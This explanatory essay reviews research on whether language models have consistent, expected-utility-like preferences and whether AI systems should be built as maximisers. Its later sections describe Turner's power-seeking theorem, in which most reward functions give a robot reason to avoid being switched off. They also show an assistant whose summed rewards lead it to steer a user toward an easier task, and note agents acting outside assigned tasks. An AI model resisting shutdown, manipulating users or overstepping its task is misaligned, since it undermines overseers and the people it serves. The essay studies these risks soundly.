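Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to disregard some choices if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is an American in Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His stepping out does not show that he wanted to be hit. Alice's case is harder because she knows what she is buying.

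Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They saw no psychological evidence for such an inner agent. Suppose a man who reasons perfectly wants cake more when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter than when it is at the back. He has made no logical mistake, so correcting his reasoning would not reveal what he "really" prefers.

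The objection affects Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule less, since that rule uses only actual choices. It applies directly to Evans and colleagues, who treat Alice's utilities before discounting as her true preferences and the discounting as her bias. Beth's detour to avoid the donuts gives this reading some support. But it shows only that she planned to prevent a later choice, and people sometimes decide afterwards that their plans were too strict. A system that helps her keep to the plan favours her earlier wish over her later one. That is easy to defend if she asked for the help, but a system that infers from her route that it should help is relying on a normative assumption.

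Sugden thinks policies should give people more opportunities instead of trying to satisfy preferences they may not have. An assistant that followed this view would tell Alice about both lunches and let her decide, but it would be little use to someone who wanted help resisting temptation.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a complete set of preferences lies ready inside each person. They propose that AI systems model human decisions in three stages:

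1. Evaluate: the person rates the options separately by each value that matters, such as pleasure or health.
2. Commensurate: the person weighs these ratings against each other, in a way that may depend on the context. Where no trade-off seems right, some options remain unranked.
3. Decide: the person acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

Suppose Alice rates donuts 9 for pleasure and 1 for health, and the café 5 for pleasure and 8 for health. At first she weights the two equally, so the café scores 6.5 and donuts 5. At the door of the donut shop, pleasure gets 80% of the weight, and donuts win by 7.4 to 5.6. Only the weights have changed. A system that learned her ratings and how the weights shift could predict her response to a healthier donut, which it could not do from a record of her lunch preferences alone.

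The model can also represent a preferential gap. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no way to weigh freedom against security, but a system with a single reward function would have to assign relative weights to them anyway. If the system used the three stages instead, it could report that the choice is hard and explain why.

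Such a model is harder to learn, however. It has ratings, weights and a decision rule to adjust, so even more explanations fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal people's values, and suggest using what language models have learned about concepts such as helpfulness. They would build this knowledge into a more structured model of human thought, because they expect a language model on its own to be a poor model of a person. Their proposal is a research programme that has not yet been tested. It also does not settle whether the change in Alice's weights is an error.

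### When a language model answers for the user

Some systems already ask a language model to judge what a person would want. The user describes her preferences in ordinary language, the model estimates what various options are worth to her, and another program fits a utility function to the estimates and uses it to choose an option. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any single utility function could fit such estimates.

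They asked how much the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model estimates that room A is worth $200 to the user and room B $260, and the hotel charges $150 and $180. B is the better deal by $30, so the model should also estimate that B could cost $30 more before the user became indifferent. An answer of −$10 would mean that the user prefers A.

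The researchers asked each of six models 300 such questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers. They then fitted dollar values to the averages, with a separate value for each item and no assumptions about which features mattered. The first three results columns show the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two compare the two kinds of question across 48 pairs of offers.

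| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Answers disagree | Preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

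For every model, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that one utility function fitted the answers for each user description. The errors for flights and apartments were small enough for many applications. The errors for hotels were much larger, perhaps partly because of the design. Each set of hotel questions had only three rooms, so three values had to fit 23 averages, while flights had 19 values to fit 38 averages.

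The two kinds of question often produced different answers, but they reversed the user's apparent preference in at most one pair in eight. When a reversal occurs, the program's choice depends on which kind of question its developer used.

Ford and colleagues did not collect any human answers, so their test cannot show which kind of question comes closer to what the user wants. People also give conflicting answers when they choose between gambles and then price them, so a model that imitated a person perfectly might fail the test. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much she has already spent, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues advise developers to check a model's judgements against those of real people where they can. Developers could sensibly start with the pairs on which the two questions point to different choices.

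## How consistent current AI systems are

Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function fitted the judgements that language models made on a user's behalf. Other researchers have looked for a utility function in the choices models make when nobody tells them which outcomes to prefer. Those choices matter because a model that shops, invests or sets priorities for someone will face trade-offs that its instructions don't cover. If one utility function and one set of probabilities fitted all of a model's past choices, developers could use them to predict what it would do next.

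### Tests that need no right answers

*Revealed Rationality* describes three tests that compare a model's answers to made-up problems only with each other. Each test uses a representation theorem that needs just a short list of answers, and scores how far those answers are from being consistent.

The simplest test is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% in Boston, 70% in New York and 20% in both cities. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, but the first two imply that the chance of rain in both cities is at least 60% + 70% − 100% = 30%. A bettor can exploit this by trading tickets that each pay $100 if their forecast comes true, at prices the model should consider fair. She sells the model a Boston ticket for $60 and a New York ticket for $70, and buys from it a ticket on rain in both cities for $20. This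 leaves her with $110, and she will owe the model at most $100 on balance, whatever the weather.

| Weather | She pays | She receives | Her final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both cities | $200 | $100 | $10 |
| Rain in one city | $100 | $0 | $10 |
| Rain in neither | $0 | $0 | $110 |

Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of bets with a guaranteed profit, called a Dutch book, exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated figures. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee for each dollar staked:

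L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if she bets against it. ω is a possible state of the weather, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in that state and 0 otherwise. The bettor in the example stakes $300 in total and is sure to win $10, so the score is 0.033. No other combination of bets scores higher. The score is also the size of the correction the figures need. Moving each by 3.3 percentage points, to 56.7%, 66.7% and 23.3%, makes them consistent.

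A model's purchases can be tested in a similar way. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs $1 and coffee $2, it buys 2 teas and 4 coffees. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 teas and 2 coffees. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $8, so no utility function that rises with both goods can explain the two purchases. By Afriat's theorem, a set of purchases fits such a function exactly when it contains no contradiction of this kind, either between two baskets or through a longer chain of them. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are, with fully consistent purchases scoring 1. The index is 0.8 here because the contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to 20% of the budget.

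A model could pass both tests and still not act on its probabilities. Echenique and Saito (2015) therefore devised a joint test of subjective expected utility (SEU), in which the model buys tickets that each pay $1 in one state of the world.

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 | $2 | $1 | 11 | 10 |
| $3 | $1 | $1 | 1 | 2 |

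These purchases pass the budget test, because the model could not have afforded the first basket with $3. But they fail the joint test, which assumes that each further dollar is worth no more than the one before. Under that assumption, a buyer who takes more rain tickets than dry tickets when rain tickets cost twice as much must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase, however, implies that the buyer thinks rain no more likely than dry weather. The score is 10/11, or 0.91, because the contradiction disappears if one ignores the difference between 10 and 11 tickets.

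According to *Revealed Rationality*, no known study had applied this joint test to language models as of August 2026. The paper adds that failing the test is not necessarily a defect, because SEU rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Comparable tests exist for maxmin expected utility.

### Evidence for coherent preferences

In early tests, AI models' budget choices appeared highly consistent. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 study in which Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others and food. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so there were few opportunities for contradictions. Wen (2025) later found that assigning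 a model a specialist role, such as economist, substantially reduced its consistency. Models' probabilities have also been less consistent. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial contradictions between related forecasts, even in models that reasoned at length.

Mazeika and colleagues made the strongest claim for coherence in 2025. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

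P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns the difference into a probability. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. Larger models made more coherent choices, and models from different developers came to have similar utilities. The fit held across translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing. The fitted functions also implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another.

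In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models from several families complied more often when they reasoned before answering, and the researchers judged that without reasoning they often failed even basic requirements. The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When choosing between a sure sum and a lottery, it switched to the lottery almost exactly when the lottery's average payout became larger. Its probability weighting was close to linear, and it showed little loss aversion. In these respects its behaviour was closer to maximising average payout than to the behaviour prospect theory describes in people.

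Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, though nothing in the prompt favoured the known chance. This resembles Ellsberg's result, but it could also reflect an estimate that the unknown chance was below 50%. No probability estimate could explain the pair of choices that Ellsberg's subjects made.

Prompts easily changed the model's attitude to risk. When told to feel afraid, it hardly ever gambled, however good the odds. Such emotional prompts lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can therefore have very different preferences under two prompts while being fairly consistent under each.

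*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all 12 models it tested were averse to risk, which seems to contradict Tak and colleagues. But these models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and they chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which stated the risk as a number. The two results are compatible if models are cautious by default and reasoning leads them to calculate averages, though nobody has tested this with the same models and gambles. The 12 models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. The strength of their preferences sometimes changed when the researchers moved an option or added a third that was clearly worse, but this affected the final choice only when two options were nearly equal.

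### Improved options that win less often

A fitted utility function summarises choices a model has already made. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether its preferences extend to new cases. They selected 100 statements from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. If the original statement were that a country allows peaceful protest, for instance, a worse version might require a permit and a better one might add police protection.

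Each model then chose between every version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. As the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often over a given statement. Otherwise its preferences may form a cycle, in which it prefers the improved version to the original, the original to the other statement, and the other statement to the improved version.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step series never fell. The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

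| Model | Series that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The models identified the better version in 97% of direct comparisons between two versions. Their choices were most orderly on topics such as protecting species and least orderly on religion and personal freedom.

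The measure is strict because a single small dip fails the whole series, and most series rose overall. It is also too lenient in one way, because a model that gives the same answer whichever version it sees produces a flat line and passes. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. The results show that a utility function can fit a model's past choices well and still mispredict what happens when an option gets slightly better. They don't show that models lack preferences, and knowing how good a version was did help predict their choices.

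### One ranking or several

Random error could explain some of these reversals. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The condition holds if each option has one fixed utility and the model adds independent random errors of the same kind to each.

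The study tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill, with 50 items in each task. All seven models violated the condition significantly in every task, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

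Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it follows each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Its choices form a cycle although none of its rankings does. The same thing can happen when a group of people votes.

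In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted new comparisons at least as well as one with a single ranking. In the runaway car task, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings and Gemma 4 31B needed one. Needing several rankings doesn't necessarily mean that an AI system has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in some of its population rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Several rankings also can't explain every violation of the condition, because Gemma 4 31B violated it even in tasks where the researchers found only one ranking.

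Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for the idea. They asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama 4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok which of two moral violations was worse. The models answered without reasoning, and the researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's output. They had 12 sets of choices for each model, 60 in all.

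| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The model favours one ranking in every pair, however slightly | 60% |
| The model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair | 13% |
| Some mixture of rankings produces the exact probabilities | 22% |

A mixture of rankings fits fewer sets than a single ranking does, because a single ranking only has to match which answer is more likely, while a mixture has to match the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model judges X worse than Y 95% of the time and Y worse than Z 95% of the time. Any mixture that matches those probabilities must rank X as worse than Z at least 90% of the time. If the model judges X worse than Z only 60% of the time, its more likely answers still fit a single ranking, but no mixture can produce its probabilities.

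The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Chawla and colleagues asked which description predicts better and allowed for some purely random choices, while Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit. Wasson and colleagues also show that pooling answers can mislead. Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed a model's ranking, or the way it failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when each model's answers were averaged over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models formed a coherent moral ranking and passed the mixture test. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings without accounting for the order of options, so some of the structure they found could have a similar origin.

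### Values that change with the task

Mazeika and colleagues had shown that rewording a question makes little difference to a model's preferences. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task, having models choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

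The broad order of values was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings of the same 50 outcomes in two different contexts, where 1 means identical. But 61% of the outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system's self-modification above preventing one person's death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

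Exchange rates were even less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure should be treated with caution, because a ratio of two utilities can change enormously when one of them is close to zero. Measuring every outcome against a large sum of money reduces this problem, but the rate between money and human lives still varied by a factor of 1.89.

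These findings do not contradict the earlier ones about rewording, because the earlier checks did not change the task. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Paraphrasing the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of tests, changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%, and changing the task did so in 37%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so the larger models were not more stable.

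Some of this may be reasonable, because a model that writes a video script is writing on behalf of the person who will read it aloud, and may choose what that person would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. Either way, a value that researchers measure by asking a question on its own is a poor guide to what the model will choose during another task.

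### Preferences that do not motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for things they want, as people usually do. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The functions predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so by this standard the preferences were highly coherent.

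The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three other language models compared the entries from the two versions without knowing which was which. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also made other changes to the prompt.

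| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such request | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning has a harmful result | No result mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models did better work when the prompt urged them to, so they had room to improve. They also wrote worse entries when winning would do harm, which shows that consequences could affect their work. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, which may be why that consequence affected their work and the fitted preferences did not.

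This counts against reading a fitted utility function as a set of goals that a model pursues everywhere, though the preferences may still affect some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a charity is a choice between outcomes, so it is much closer to the original questions than writing a better essay is.

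### Sensible decisions from wrong probabilities

Consistent choices can still turn out badly if the agent's probabilities are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered programming jobs to Llama, GPT and Claude models. A model earned $1 for each accepted job it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers selected jobs that each model had a 50% chance of completing. Suppose a model puts its chance of success at 80%. It expects to earn 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = 60 cents per job, so it accepts, but on average it earns nothing.

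Every model was overconfident, but given the probabilities they stated, their decisions were roughly what an expected-utility maximiser would choose. This is weaker evidence than a pass on the joint test, because the researchers fitted a utility function to each model and the payoffs were very simple. *Revealed Rationality* reports that Yamin and colleagues (2026) looked at more varied decisions and found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

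Each model received nine offers in a row and saw the results of the jobs it accepted. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they turned down more work. They had not become much better at telling which jobs they could do. All the models still expected to succeed more than half the time.

A model's errors can be systematic, like this overconfidence, or vary at random from one attempt to the next. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes only the random part. Qian and He found that this voting brought models' answers closer to the best achievable ones, so at least some of the shortfall was random. Longer reasoning also helped, but each increase in length helped less. Their tests covered models from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.5.

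Systematic error can grow during long tasks. Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models fix bugs in real software, with up to 70 actions per task, and asked them after each action how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The reasoning models were no better at judging their chances than the others, even though reasoning improves compliance with the axioms. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither this experiment nor the other studies described here included the strongest models of September 2026, so it is not known whether those models judge their own chances better.

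## Whether to build AI systems as expected-utility maximisers

Language models are only partly consistent, and developers could train them to be more consistent. Whether developers should do so depends on what users would gain from a consistent system and on what that system would do if it had a single complete ranking of outcomes.

### The appeal of a consistent adviser

People may favour an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it, but oppose it when told that 10% die. They may also keep a failing share just to avoid admitting a loss. Few would want an AI medical or financial adviser to copy these mistakes. Naudé expects AI systems to overcome such biases, because they face fewer computational limits than people do and because developers can build in error correction.

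Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that models that learn from human data absorb human biases. They add that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by standards that differ from their training goals. For AI systems that make decisions in medicine or diplomacy, they want clearly defined criteria for the output and training objectives that match those criteria. The expected-utility axioms could supply some of the criteria.

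A system that obeyed the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would also be easier to audit. Suppose an AI medical adviser's decisions can lead to 100 possible outcomes. An auditor who could assume nothing about its preferences would have to check 4,950 pairs of outcomes and an endless number of gambles between them. If its preferences obey the axioms, 100 numbers, one for each outcome, describe them all. The auditor could then calculate what risk of paralysis the adviser would accept for a given chance of a cure.

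Utility functions have already proved useful in narrow tasks. Naudé describes how Jenkins and colleagues (2021) predicted people's choices more accurately by giving a recommender system the kind of utility function economists use. He also cites Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), who modelled 200 image classifiers as utility maximisers that lose some utility when they acquire information, and could then predict the classifiers' performance with over 94% accuracy without retraining them. Both tasks have a clear measure of success, which a general assistant often lacks.

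Naudé goes further and suggests that evolutionary pressure will eventually eliminate agents that do not try to maximise expected utility. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by von Widekind (2008) in which preferences that violate expected utility theory can survive evolution. Agents with preferential gaps can also avoid every foreseeable sure loss. The better argument for consistency is that it would benefit users, whether or not competition would force AI systems to be consistent.

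### Penalising inconsistency in training

*Revealed Rationality* proposes using its three consistency tests in training as well as evaluation. A developer would penalise the model according to how badly it fails them, using made-up problems that are easy to produce in large numbers. A second model could look for problems on which the first contradicts itself. The developer could also word the same problem in several ways, so that the penalty covered framing effects.

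If the penalty for the joint test of beliefs and preferences falls to zero, some set of probabilities and some utility function fit all the answers, so no other test of those answers could show that they violate subjective expected utility (SEU). Adding the answer to a new question could still produce a violation.

Similar training has worked for probabilities. Kim and colleagues (2026) made a model's forecasts more consistent by fine-tuning it with a penalty for inconsistency. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for how well its forecasts matched outcomes, and its forecasts also came to contradict each other less often. The second result suggests that developers may get some consistency without training for it directly, at least where they can check the answers.

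A model can avoid the penalty and still be useless. For example, a model that spends its whole budget on tea at every price passes the budget test. An AI financial adviser that consistently recommends whatever pays its owner the highest commission could also pass, and its consistency would make it better at cheating clients. *Revealed Rationality* therefore recommends using the penalties only alongside other training signals. A penalty based on subjective expected utility (SEU) would also discourage caution about unknown probabilities.

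The proposal is to test a model's consistency only within one role at a time, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

### What coherence predicts

Some researchers value the expected-utility model mainly for predicting what advanced AI systems will do. Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that it predicts very little. According to *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, his premises are that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, a robot that never moves maximises a utility function that rewards staying still.

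Richard Ngo examined the problem more closely in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, and staying put is always possible, no utility function fits this behaviour. But if the outcomes are whole histories, a utility function that values round trips can fit it.

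Ngo argues that requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at each moment would exclude reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to show whether the author has succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. The traveller also doesn't return to exactly the same state, since she is now older and remembers the trip, so her behaviour is inconsistent only if someone decides that such differences don't count.

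Tests of language models depend on assumptions that researchers add to the axioms. The budget test, for instance, assumes that tea is worth the same to the model in every question, which is sensible for a shopping assistant. Ngo would rather ask whether a system is "goal-directed", and accepts that this is a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in his two definitions of coherence over time, though not in the general argument.

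Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards goals. The most convincing source of such pressure is training. If developers reward a travel agent program for the money left at the end of the month, training will tend to eliminate $150 round trips. Predicting this requires knowing what the developers rewarded, which the axioms do not specify.

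Another response is to count only fairly simple goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure how much more likely a policy is to arise from pursuing a random reward than from picking a policy at random:

G(π) = P(π | a good policy for a random reward) / P(π | a random policy)

Suppose an agent decides each week whether to stay in its city or move to the only other one. Its reward depends only on where it lives, and the two cities are equally likely to be the better one. If we count only the best policy for each reward, the scores are as follows.

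| Policy | Chance if picked at random | Chance of being best for a random reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in the first city | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Settle in the second city | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Never move | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Move every week | 25% | 0% | 0 |

The agent that moves every week scores zero, although some utility function over histories would fit it perfectly. It scores zero because the measure allows only a restricted set of rewards, so the scores depend on that restriction. Xu and Rivera tried the approach on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They trained a classifier to recognise which policies optimisation had produced. The policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and kept more states within reach.

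Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on maths problems, training some versions on every token of a text and others on only one or ten. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these versions apart, even on a different set of problems. This is evidence about how the models were trained, but only indirect evidence about whether they have goals.

### Why many goals reward power

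The policies in Xu and Rivera's small environments fit a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, one of which it must choose and stay in. The four possible endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, the best ending is one of the rooms, so three quarters of these goals give the robot a reason not to switch itself off, although none of them includes survival as an aim. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

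Turner and colleagues generalised this argument. In many environments where one choice leaves more options open than another, the choice with more options is optimal for most reward functions. They define the power of a state as roughly the average value an optimal agent could get from it across many possible goals. Money and computing power are similarly useful for many goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment completely, finds the best policy, and cares enough about the future for distant options to matter. An agent rewarded only for the next minute may gain nothing from entering the corridor. Like Xu and Rivera's measure, the theorem attaches rewards to states, which Ngo considers too narrow.

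The word "most" also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, while developers do not pick goals at random. Switching off is best in six of the 24 orders, and a developer can try to train for one of those, although training may produce a different goal from the intended one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful with capable agents that have open-ended, long-term goals. It does not show that a typical trained system will seek power, or that an agent that avoids being switched off would harm anyone.

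### Goals that a reward cannot express

Developers who build a maximiser must still specify its goal, and the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the latest step, cannot express every goal. David Abel and others proved in 2021 that this is true even in small environments. Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and can keep left or right at each. Pedestrians can get used to either habit, so the robot should keep to the same side at both junctions, whichever side that is. If it kept left at the first junction, it will keep left at the second only if left earns more there than right. But the reward ignores the earlier choice, so a robot that kept right at the first junction would also earn more by switching to left.

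| Policy | Wanted? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | yes | a + b |
| Right, right | yes | c + d |
| Left, right | no | a + d |
| Right, left | no | c + b |

No choice of numbers makes both wanted policies better than both unwanted ones, because each pair earns a + b + c + d in total. If each wanted policy earns 10, for example, the unwanted ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

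The goal is coherent, since it can be described by a utility of 1 for keeping to one side and 0 for switching. The robot only needs a reward that depends on which way it turned before. This fits Bowling and colleagues' result that any goal obeying the four axioms can be expressed as a reward based on the whole history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend "reward machines", which track the relevant events so that the reward can depend on them. A reward for Ngo's thousand-year book would likewise need a reliable record of the book's readers.

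A numerical reward ranks every outcome, so it cannot represent a goal that leaves some outcomes unranked, even if the system has memory. Suppose a user cannot decide between teaching and music, and a careers assistant has a utility function that ranks teaching slightly higher. Each time the assistant chooses which vacancy to mention or which course to recommend, it favours teaching. After a year, the user may be a teacher without ever having decided to become one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to respect such gaps in people's preferences, and give careers and the structure of society as examples of choices that a system should not quietly make for people.

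### Preferences that are complete only within a context

People are usually willing to weigh their values against each other for a particular task, even if they would not do so for their whole lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that AI systems should be like tools, with complete preferences within each task and no goal of affecting anything outside it. In 2024 they thought that most existing AI systems already worked this way, because these systems ran a limited computation, stopped when they had an answer and did not represent the world around them. But in 2026 some AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks, so developers can no longer expect capable systems to stay within bounds by default.

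Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already considered what to do about assistants that work across many tasks and understand their surroundings. The obvious solution is a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state s and the context c, which is whatever task the user has set. But an agent that adds up its rewards over time has the utility function

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

and this function also ranks the contexts. Suppose an assistant has four hours with a user who wants to complete a tax return. Helping with the tax return earns 2 an hour, and helping with a quiz earns 8, because quizzes are easier. The assistant can help with the tax return from the start, or spend the first hour promoting the quiz and earn nothing in that hour.

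| First hour | Total if the user sticks to the tax return | Total if the user then switches to the quiz | Chance of a switch | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the tax return | 8 | 26 | 10% | 9.8 |
| Promote the quiz | 6 | 24 | 80% | 20.4 |

The assistant promotes the quiz, even though its reward in each context correctly measures how well it does the task there.

A developer might try to balance the rewards, so that an hour of either task is worth 2. Helping then has an expected total of 8 and promoting the quiz 6. But if the developer sets the quiz reward at 3 by mistake, promoting the quiz again has the higher expected total, 8.4 to 8.3. To keep the balance, the developer would have to know how much reward the assistant could get in every context and how easily it could influence the user.

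Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead adapt Thornley's proposal for shutdown. They group possible histories by their schedule of contexts, meaning which tasks the user sets and when each begins. The agent can compare any two histories with the same schedule, and has a preferential gap between any two with different schedules. In the example, it compares figures only within each column of totals. Promoting the quiz lowers the total by 2 in both columns, so the assistant helps with the tax return. This remains true whether the quiz earns 3, 8 or 800 an hour.

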